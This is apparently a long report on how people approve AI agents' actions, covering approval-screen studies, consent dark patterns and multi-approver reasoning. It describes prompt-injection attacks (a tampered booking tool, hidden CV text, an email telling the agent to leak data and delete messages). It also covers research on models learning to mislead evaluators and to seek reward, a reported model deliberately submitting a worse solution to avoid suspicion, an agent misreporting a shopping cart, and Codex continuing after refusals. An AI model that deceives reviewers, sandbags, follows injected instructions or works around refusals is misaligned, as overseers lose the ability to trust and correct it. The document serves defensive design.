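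The researchers judged that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 cases the actions ran under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not its effects. Some cases fell into both groups. The collection can't show how often bad prompts cause harm, because people are more likely to report dramatic failures than small ones, and nobody counted the prompts that caused no trouble. Users who never realised that a prompt had misled them wouldn't have reported it.

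Even a short command can be impossible to judge on its own. `python3 setup.py` runs a file called setup.py, which might install a library or delete the user's photographs. A developer who understands the command still has to open the file to find out what it will do.

A small detail can also completely change what a command does. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (~). On many systems that character is also shorthand for the user's home folder. The agent hadn't marked it as an ordinary character, so the command deleted the home folder. An approver who knew about the file would have had good reason to think the command was correct.

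Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine whether the user could recover from the damage, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took considerable effort, and 40% involved some irreversible loss.

### One request rewritten

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The user had asked it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo. Codex asked to run a small script with several parts. The script stops if anything goes wrong, checks that the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement, and then searches the file for both words. Only this part changes anything:

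`sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`

Here `sed` is a text-editing program, `-i` makes it overwrite the original file, and the two dots mean that the file is one folder above the one where the agent is working. The researchers' example shows the effect in a form that anyone can read, with the file's location and its text before and after. A request based on that information might look like this:

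> Change one file outside the project folder?
>
> Effect: replaces "hello" with "replaced" in /home/user/foo. One line will change.
>
> Scope: changes no other file and sends nothing over the network.
>
> Undo: this command doesn't keep the old version. We have saved a copy, and you can restore it from the History menu.
>
> Allow this change / Don't allow

The request's title includes the fact that the change is outside the project, which is what would most likely surprise somebody. Here the user had named the file, so they can approve in a few seconds. If the agent had picked a different file, its name would be in the first line under the title instead of near the end of a script.

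The last line is acceptable only if the software has saved a copy. Otherwise it should state that the old version will be lost. Swapping the words back doesn't always restore the file, though an agent might claim that it does. If the file already contained the word "replaced", reversing the edit would change those instances too.

The original prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. That option appears to cover every later edit the agent makes with that program, in any file, but to someone thinking about one word in one file, it looks like a way to avoid being asked the same question again. A button that grants more than the action on the screen needs a label that states its scope, such as "Allow any further changes to this file until the task is finished".

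Nobody has tested this particular wording. The closest evidence comes from a screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment that stated the consequence, but the result was inconclusive. Simple, careful wording barely improved people's understanding of certificate warnings, so it may not help much here either. A file edit is easier to explain than an intercepted connection, but a designer should still check that people understand the card. The designer could show people the card, take it away, and ask which file will change and whether they could get the old version back.

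### When nobody knows the effect in advance

The sed command can be translated because its text shows what it will do, whereas the effect of a command like `python3 setup.py` depends on the script it runs. Weng's design labels an action uninspectable when it can't decode it. That label would be accurate here, but it would give the approver little to judge.

A better option is to limit what the program can do and describe the limit. If the system lets the program write only inside one folder and blocks its network access, the request can state both facts without any analysis of the code. The approver still doesn't know what the program will do, but they know the worst it could do and can decide whether to accept that.

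Zhong and colleagues take a different approach with a file system called YoloFS, which lets the agent run commands without asking and holds every change to the user's files in a separate area. At the end, the user sees a list of files the agent has created, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to make the changes permanent. The user is therefore asked about changes that have already happened and that the software has recorded. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the changes waited for the user's decision.

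A list of files can still be hard to judge. In the researchers' illustration, a malicious script adds a line to `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`, deletes `/var/log/audit/audit.log` and renames itself `~/.bashrc`. All three changes would alarm an experienced administrator, but many other people would see only unfamiliar names. In plain words, the script lets a stranger log in to the computer, erases a record of what happened, and arranges to run again whenever the user opens a command window. No program could write such explanations for every file, but a designer could prepare them for the few dozen files that attackers value most.

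Holding changes back doesn't help when the harm comes from reading a file, because a read can't be undone. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. Its sample question, "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?", is accurate and short, but users can judge it only if they recognise the file name. A clearer wording would be "Let this program read the secret key you use to log in to other computers?" A user who only wanted to build a project would see a good reason to refuse.

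## Judging a request when the AI supplied the evidence

A user who only wants to build a project can refuse to let an agent read their secret key, because they know the build shouldn't require one. But if the agent had reported ten minutes earlier that the build failed because it couldn't log in to a private server, the same request would be just as accurate and would now look reasonable.

People judge a request against what they already know about the task, and after an hour of delegated work, much of that knowledge comes from the agent. The agent wrote the progress summary and the files and reported the test results. Trusted rendering protects the text of the request, but it doesn't protect this background information.

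### Whether people notice a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built nine tasks in which an attacker had compromised the agent. In one, the user asks for the best way to make a trip. The attacker has altered the description of one ride company's booking tool so that the agent overstates a competitor's fare by $10. An approval card for the resulting booking could still show the correct company and price, because the false fare is in the comparison that led the user to choose that company.

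In another task, hidden text in a candidate's CV raises that candidate in the agent's ranking. A third has the agent report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who isn't severely depressed. In a fourth, an incoming email contains instructions for the agent to send the attacker personal details and then delete both messages.

The researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each three of the tasks as ordinary work. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. The questionnaire asked whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and the researchers counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing.

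| Warning | Everyone | Technical professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| An icon and reminder beside every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| A dialog that interrupted when output was suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The question was about noticing, not refusing, so these figures aren't catch rates. Someone could feel uneasy and accept the agent's work anyway, or reject a clumsy cover letter without suspecting an attack. The measure is also generous, since just 2.7% of people who saw only the opening notice correctly described what had happened. Because every task contained an attack, we can't tell how many people would have answered "Unsure" about an agent that was working properly.

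Some attacks left very little to notice. In the cover-letter task, the visible sign was "University" spelled "Universität". In the travel task, a user would have had to look up the competitor's fare. The low rates may therefore reflect how few signs the output contained more than how carelessly people read it.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports assigning 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, presumably because they noticed one in at least one of their three tasks. Most people evidently missed most of the attacks, but the comparison between warnings is less certain. The interrupting dialog also had an advantage in the study, because a real product would first have to work out which output was suspicious.

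Li and colleagues conclude that experts are more susceptible, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". But the gaps are only three or four percentage points, and they report no significance test, so it is safer to conclude that technical knowledge didn't help.

Their finding about trust is also hard to interpret. People who trusted the agent's output less were more likely to notice something odd (23% against 7%), but they rated their trust after the task, when noticing something could already have lowered it.

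### When the tests pass

Technical skill did help in a study of programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They easily found defects that made a check fail, so many of them were apparently relying on failed checks to know when to look harder.

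Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. These results may differ from Li and colleagues' because the programmers had the requirements and the code, and could run it on their own examples, whereas a user of the dishonest travel agent saw only a plausible price.

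Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower review finds more defects, since fixing a defect also takes time.

The agent in this study had no control over the checks. Many coding agents write and run their own tests, and "all tests passed" is weaker evidence when the agent also chose what to test.

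An agent can misreport its work without any attacker. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates websites. One participant asked it to order food. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed this, but the cart held only two. Even if an approval request for that order showed the correct shop and price, the participant would still think they were getting three items.

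*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch such errors. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that overseeing an agent requires, among other things, "an independent basis for judgment", which the person reading the shopping log didn't have.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. A cumulative violation is visible only when someone connects the request to earlier steps. Their invoice example is cumulative because nothing about report.csv or its recipient looks wrong until someone learns that the file holds raw invoice rows.

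An experiment with 80 volunteers compared four approval screens. The last column below shows how strong an approval is as evidence, where 1 means the approval adds nothing.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 1.7 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 2.1 |
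| User's instructions and a log in time order added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 2.7 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 3.5 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last two screens contain identical information, so any difference in their results reflects how it was organised. After the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between people, the organised screen lowered the rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so organising the facts probably helped but may have done nothing.

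The one-sentence explanation didn't help with the violations that were hardest to see, which depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

The organised screen follows four design principles:

1. **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction exactly, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
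2. **Bind the review to the exact action.** It takes the tool, file and recipient from a trusted monitor, which checks again if any of them change after the review.
3. **Compose the consequence.** A single statement joins the action to its history. In the example it explains that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor.
4. **Keep every claim checkable.** The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the screen marks anything missing from the record.

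The screen never labels the request a violation, so the approver has to compare the consequence with the restriction. This seems right for instructions that only the user can interpret, but the approver also has to trust whatever wrote the statement of the consequence. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a further study in which some statements are deliberately wrong, to see whether people open the evidence and notice the errors.

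### Approval as a training signal

An agent can also learn to produce work that looks better than it is. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model's responses are scored and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer could use approval decisions in the same way, rewarding work that people approved.

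Let c be the share of a model's work that is correct, a the share of correct work that people approve, and b the share of incorrect work that they approve. The overall approval rate is

c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Suppose half the work is correct, and people approve 90% of correct work and 40% of incorrect work. The approval rate is 65%. If the model improves until 80% of its work is correct, approval rises to 80%. Approval also rises to 80% if the model's work gets no better but its mistakes become harder to spot, so that people approve 70% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally. In the second case, approval becomes weaker evidence that work is correct, because correct work is only about 1.3 times as likely to be approved as incorrect work, down from about 2.3 times.

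An AI can supply misleading evidence without any intention to deceive. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hold its hand in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's viewpoint. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, rather than by asking them to watch more carefully.

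Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They scored the outputs with automated substitutes for human judgement, which for programs meant checking whether the code passed the two easiest tests. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

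| Task | Wrong work accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, scored by a model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. Their wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence, and their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators tried at least as hard as before, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

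Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the scoring model never received the story at all. When they repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of the model exploiting its scores.

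The cause isn't fully settled, because the exploitation also did not return when Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the newer model. They didn't repeat the tests with people. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that ordinary training would have produced effects as large as Wen and colleagues reported.

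The criticism makes the 2024 results poor evidence about well-run training, but the same problem can arise in approval steps. A scoring model that can't see the story can reward only how convincing an answer sounds, and a person who sees only the agent's account of its work is in much the same position.

More recent work examines whether training teaches models to try to satisfy the grader, the process that scores them. This is hard to observe because a model that follows its developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader whenever the two agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two motives by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. They trained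 the other on documents that swapped the two. The model is seeking reward to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

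In a set of 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader over users or developers. Their choices between two parties other than the grader changed little over the run. This suggests that training made them more responsive to graders in particular, although the strength of the trend varied across tests.

Højmark and colleagues also review 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which showed that models trained to exploit flawed scoring behaved worse on unfamiliar prompts too. They also cite a 2026 Anthropic report on a version of its Claude Mythos model that gained access to answers it wasn't supposed to have. The model then shaped the evidence for a possible reviewer by handing in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

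These results don't measure how often today's agents mislead the people who approve their actions. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the grader they had learned about was an automated process, not a person at an approval screen. But the results are a reason for developers to be careful about rewarding agents for getting approvals. Developers also can't tell from a long record of approved requests whether an agent is doing what its user wants or only what its approver will accept.

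### Records the agent can't edit

One remedy is to give the approver a history that doesn't come from the agent. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a recorder outside the agent captures every call the agent makes to a tool, with its real details and effects. A tracker also follows where data came from. When the agent writes a new file, the tracker applies the rule

origins of the new file ⊇ origins of input 1 ∪ … ∪ origins of input k.

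The rule is that a new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it, so copying sensitive data into a file with a harmless name doesn't hide it. This rule can't identify a violation on its own, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw invoices. The monitor therefore also has to consider how the agent made the file. Its verdict is "allowed", "violation" or, when the record is incomplete, "unknown".

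The researchers tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent was about to break the user's rules. It raised an alert at 107, returned "unknown" at 6 and missed 7. It also raised 5 false alerts at 120 harmless points. When they let it block violations and unknowns without asking anyone, the number of harmful runs that succeeded fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

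These results depend on a complete record. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations with the full record, but only 51 when part of it was missing. Blocking every "unknown" then cut the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%. If an agent can use a tool that the recorder doesn't cover, the history will omit the actions the approver most needs to see.

An independent record would have helped with some of Li and colleagues' attacks. It would have preserved the emails that the agent deleted and shown the competitor's fare before the agent added $10. It would have helped less with the CV, because somebody would have had to read the hidden text in the record and realise that it had changed the ranking.

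### Checking the outcome

Another remedy is to check what the agent achieved instead of how its work looks. This suits training because developers can wait for the result before giving a reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained on the substitutes for human judgement.

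An approval request usually comes before there is any outcome to check. A designer can sometimes provide one by running the action on a copy, but that doesn't work for an email or a payment.

The check also has to measure the right thing. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had checks that faulty code could pass. A weak check can do more damage when it is used to reward a model during training, because the model then learns to satisfy the check. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted this version's behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Checks are more trustworthy if the agent didn't write them and can't predict them.

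### Helping the approver read the evidence

A complete record of an agent's work is too long for most people to read, but software could summarise it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of 12 people each. People using the standard log found it tedious and missed small but important errors. The team tried three kinds of summary, then built a new screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

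People found errors faster with the new screen, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the standard log were, by 0.85 standard deviations. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. These figures are rough because only twelve people took part. Still, a clear and well-organised account can evidently reassure people about work they haven't checked.

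Hossain and colleagues found the opposite. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the organised screen than with the plain log. Chance could explain the difference between the two studies. It may also matter that every statement on Hossain and colleagues' screen was correct and linked to a trusted record, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants reviewed an agent that made mistakes.

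Warnings can also give false reassurance. In Li and colleagues' study, some participants who missed an attack trusted the system more because it had shown them security alerts.

The interrupting dialog worked much better in some of their tasks than in others. Compared with the opening notice, it raised the share of people who noticed something from 9.8% to 50% for a web search with invented citations, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the altered fare. Li and colleagues think this is because a search result is easier to check than a travel plan. They didn't test that explanation, and the groups were small, but it suggests an easy improvement. The screen can link each fact the decision depends on to a source that the agent didn't write, such as the competitor's own price page.

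## Making refusal as easy as approval

An approver who has checked every fact against an independent source still has to press one of the buttons on the screen, and the layout affects which one they press. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make. It can work on a genuine screen where every word is true. Five kinds matter most for approval requests:

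- **Missing or buried refusal:** the first screen offers "Accept" and "Settings", and "Reject" appears only after a click on "Settings".
- **Preselected choice:** the screen opens with an answer already marked, so anyone who presses "Continue" gives that answer.
- **Unequal prominence:** "Accept" is a bright button and "Reject" is grey text.
- **Repeated asking:** the request comes back after a refusal.
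- **Wording that shames:** the label on the refusal makes it sound foolish or selfish.

Such designs are common in cookie consent banners. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the banners of 680 websites popular in Britain. Half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% let visitors reject everything in as few clicks as accepting. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports that dark patterns are still pervasive and often appear on the screens where people try to withdraw consent.

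### What the cookie experiments measured

Ticking boxes in advance produced the biggest differences. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Some banners had a tick box for each category of cookie. Among visitors who answered these, 83.55% accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. A company that supplies banners to 2,000 other websites found a similar gap in three million records, with 98.8% accepting when the boxes were ticked and 5.6% when they weren't.

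Neither rate shows how many people wanted the cookies. About 85% of the site's visitors normally left within ten seconds, and someone in that much of a hurry presses "Submit" without changing any boxes, so the comparison mostly measures how many people leave a form as they find it. Many visitors also ignored the banner. Among everyone who saw it with the boxes already ticked, about 30% of people on phones and tablets and 10% of those on computers accepted all the cookies.

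Nouwens and colleagues tested whether people accept more often when refusing takes extra steps. They had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that added consent banners to the websites they visited. Each person responded to eight banner designs, four times each. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page, while leaving it on a later page, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants went past the first page only 7% of the time.

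Forty people, mostly students, is a small sample. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) used a similar extension with 563 Americans, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of their own browsing. The extension passed each answer on to the website when it could, so the choices had real effects. The table shows the results for the participants' own browsing, with changes in percentage points.

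| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject all" hidden behind "Settings" | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept all" moved to the top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept all" at the top, other buttons grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject all" moved to the top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept all" hidden behind "Settings" | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |

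Hiding the refusal cut rejections by about two-thirds, while colour and order had little effect. Acceptance rose much less than in Nouwens and colleagues' experiment. It isn't clear why, but the larger study is probably the better guide. Colour mattered more on the German site. When "Accept" was the only option, 50.8% of mobile visitors pressed it when it was a highlighted button, compared with 39.2% when it was a plain text link.

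The same people also gave different answers depending on how the banner arranged the options. Farronato and colleagues found that 30.8% of participants varied their choices from one website to another with the neutral banner alone, and 68.9% did with all six designs included. An acceptance rate therefore reflects the banner's design as well as what people want.

Even a neutral banner doesn't reliably show what people want. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) cites a warning that people in experiments may accept out of habit. Acceptance rates also vary between studies. Farronato and colleagues cite *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (Bielova, Litvine and colleagues, 2024), an experiment in France with 3,947 participants, which found an acceptance rate of 83% without any steering.

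Closing a cookie banner is especially hard to interpret. In Farronato and colleagues' survey, 52.2% of participants thought that closing it meant refusing, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. The researchers still estimate that the best banner would show every option and treat closing as acceptance, because most of their participants wanted to accept. That reasoning may suit cookies, where a wrong yes usually does little harm, but it doesn't suit a request to delete files or send money, where one wrong approval can do more harm than hundreds of unnecessary refusals.

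### Wearing people down in a subscription offer

Most people barely think about what they agree to in a cookie banner. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested an offer that would cost money. They told American survey participants that they had been signed up for a data protection and identity theft plan, free at first and then with a monthly fee. The plan didn't exist, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

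One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, in which the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already selected, and "Other options". To refuse, people had to choose "Other options" and then select a statement that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. A third group saw an aggressive version, which added pages about identity theft that each had to stay open for ten seconds, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

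Acceptance was 11% with the plain offer, 26% with the mild design and 42% with the aggressive one. In a presentation to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) counted people who quit the survey before answering as refusals, and the rates were 11%, 25% and 37%.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so about 11% of the third group would have accepted a plain offer. Even if all of them also accepted the aggressive one, roughly 26 of every 37 acceptances (70%) came from people who would have declined a plain offer.

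The aggressive design made people angry. The mild one more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash, so a company can't assume its approval screen is fair just because nobody complains.

### What the law requires

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. According to Nouwens and colleagues, a pre-ticked box does not count as valid consent, as the Planet49 case confirmed, and neither does continued use of a website. They also note that Britain's regulator considers it unlawful to emphasise "agree" over "reject".

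Hiding the option to refuse can lead to a large fine. *Cookiescanner* (2023) cites a €150 million fine against Google, which showed the option to refuse only after users clicked another button. Slides by Bielova and colleagues list putting the decline option on a second page as unlawful, but put a question mark beside whether giving "accept" and "decline" identical designs is enough to comply.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in 2023 for enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle, including $1.5 billion for refunds. The settlement requires Amazon to show a clear button for declining Prime, and the button can no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon must also let people cancel easily, by the same method they used to sign up.

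The European Commission proposed changes to the cookie rules in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, people could refuse with a single click, and a website would then have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Websites would also have to respect a preference set once in the browser. The evidence on consumer welfare favours the browser setting. In the May 2026 version of their study, Farronato and colleagues estimate that browser-level controls improve welfare 150% more than banning manipulative designs does. In the 2025 version, they attribute most of the benefit to the time people save.

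These rules don't cover most approvals of an AI agent's actions. The GDPR governs consent to the use of personal data, and the Amazon case concerned a subscription. A coding agent's request to delete a folder usually involves neither, so the designer largely decides whether refusing is as easy as approving.

### How far this carries over to agents

The experiments described here measured answers to cookie banners and a subscription offer, so applying them to agents is an inference. Someone using an agent has asked for the work and wants most of its actions to go ahead, whereas a website visitor never asked for the cookies. Suppose a coding agent's prompt has three options:

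> Yes
>
> Yes, and don't ask again
>
> No, and explain what to do instead

If "Yes" is already selected when the prompt appears, pressing Enter approves the action. The cookie results suggest that people in a hurry will leave the selection as it is. Claude Code's users already approve more than nine in ten prompts, so the overall approval rate would rise only slightly, and a company probably wouldn't notice the change in its logs. The harm would come from approving the few requests that people should have refused.

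With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the approval rate was 85.8% for harmless requests and 24.2% for unsafe ones, so an approval was 3.5 times as likely for a harmless request. If a hypothetical new layout showed the same facts but turned half of the refusals in each group into approvals, the rates would rise to 92.9% and 62.1%. An approval would then be only 1.5 times as likely for a harmless request as for an unsafe one.

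Users can stop the prompts by granting standing permission but not by refusing, so a person who always says no has to keep saying it. Many users grant standing permission, but that doesn't show whether they judged the actions safe or only wanted the prompts to stop. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22.4% of practitioners said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. An option such as "No, and don't ask again for this task" would let them give a lasting answer too.

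The third option makes refusing more work than approving if the user has to type an explanation. An optional text box is useful because it lets the user redirect the agent.

Users also lose more by refusing if the agent then stops working altogether. People may accept simply because they expect such a loss. When Utz and colleagues asked website visitors what would happen if they declined cookies, 28 of the 94 who answered expected to lose access to the site, and another 17 expected parts of it to stop working. Very few visitors took the survey, so these shares may not be typical. Sometimes some loss is unavoidable. An agent can't email a report if its user won't let it send email, but it can still finish the report and save it as a draft.

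The opposite problem is an agent that carries on despite a refusal. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether its new method stayed within the limits they had set. The study recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. For example, an agent that is only told not to open a password file could still get the password another way, so the user should also be able to refuse anything that requires the password.

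Each time the agent repeats a refused request, it has another chance to get a yes. An approver who refuses a harmful request 80% of the time has a 49% chance of approving it at least once in three requests, if each decision is independent. That chance may be lower if the approver remembers saying no, or higher if they are tired of being asked.

Designers sometimes deliberately make refusal easier than approval. Chrome's certificate warning hides the link for continuing, and the browser card in *The Verifiable Action Card* gives "Deny" the most prominent place. This is reasonable for rare, irreversible actions, but it also blocks things people want. When Farronato and colleagues hid "accept all", acceptance fell from 61% to about 18%, and most of those who no longer accepted closed the banner instead. An agent that made every approval this awkward would get little done, and its users would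 soon look for a way to turn the prompts off.

### A test of balance

An auditor working alone can do the first five checks below in a few minutes, using a harmless request. The first two are based on the minimum conditions that Nouwens and colleagues used for cookie banners. Only 11.8% of the websites they examined met those conditions.

1. **Count the steps.** Approve the request once and refuse it once, counting every click, keystroke, forced wait and compulsory explanation. Refusing should take no more than approving.

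2. **Do nothing deliberate.** Press Enter as soon as the request appears, then try closing the window and letting the request time out. None of these should approve the action.

3. **Compare the options.** Both should be on the first screen, at the same size and with equally strong colours. Each label should state what will happen, without praising or blaming the person who chooses it.

4. **Compare how long the answers last.** If the screen offers a lasting yes, it should offer a lasting no beside it. Withdrawing a lasting yes should take no more steps than giving it did.

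5. **Refuse and watch.** The agent should continue with any work that doesn't depend on the action. It shouldn't repeat the request unless something relevant has changed, or get the same result by another route without asking.

6. **Swap the layout.** For harmless requests, randomly give half the approvers a version in which "approve" and "refuse" have exchanged places, colours and default settings. If the layout is balanced, the approval rates should be about the same. Detecting a difference between 90% and 95% takes roughly 430 requests with each layout, and more if the same few people answer most of them.

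A screen that favours approval on any of these checks needs changing. If it favours refusal, the designer should be able to name the harm that justifies this and show how many harmless requests people refuse as a result.

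## Adding a second approver or a second channel

Even with a balanced screen, one person still makes the decision and will sometimes approve something harmful. Organisations often require two or three people to approve large payments and other serious actions, but this works well only if they don't all make the same mistake.

### When three approvers are better than one

Suppose each of three approvers misses 20% of harmful requests, and a harmful request goes ahead only if all three miss it. If their mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely, together they miss

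0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. If one false display feeds all three, they all miss the request, and the second and third approvals add nothing.

Each independent approval also multiplies the evidence that a request is harmless. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people were about 3.5 times as likely to approve a harmless request as an unsafe one. Three independent people using that screen would be more than 40 times as likely to all approve a harmless request as an unsafe one. Requiring all three approvals would also block more useful work, because people approved 85.8% of harmless requests individually, and all three would approve only about 63%.

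Most real groups fall between full independence and none. Let s be the share of harmful requests that arrive with a false display nobody can see through, m each person's miss rate on the others, and n the number of approvers. The group misses

s + (1 − s) × mⁿ.

With s at 5% and m at 20%, three approvers miss 5.8% and ten miss 5.0%. Adding approvers cannot bring the miss rate below s. An attacker who can falsify the display will do so every time, so s is 100% for that attacker's requests.

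Approvers can miss the same harmful requests even when every display is accurate, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of the harmful requests are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each person misses 40% of the rest. Each person's average miss rate is still 20%, but all three approvers miss the same request 3.2% of the time, four times the 0.8% expected if their mistakes were independent. Approvers may also rely on one another. Someone who sees two names on a request has a reason to read it less carefully, and the first person to sign may assume that the others will check.

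The 15 language models that approved the email with the hidden blind copy came from nine vendors, but all of them read the same sentence from the agent. A company that adds a second AI reviewer gains little if both reviewers see only the agent's account.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, held a large amount of ether (the Ethereum network's currency) in a cold wallet. A cold wallet keeps its signing keys off the internet. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign off on the transfer that thieves exploited, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer.

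The signers reviewed a transfer on a website run by another company, Safe, whose software collects signatures from several people and releases the funds once enough have signed. Zhou then signed the transfer with a hardware wallet, which holds the signing key.

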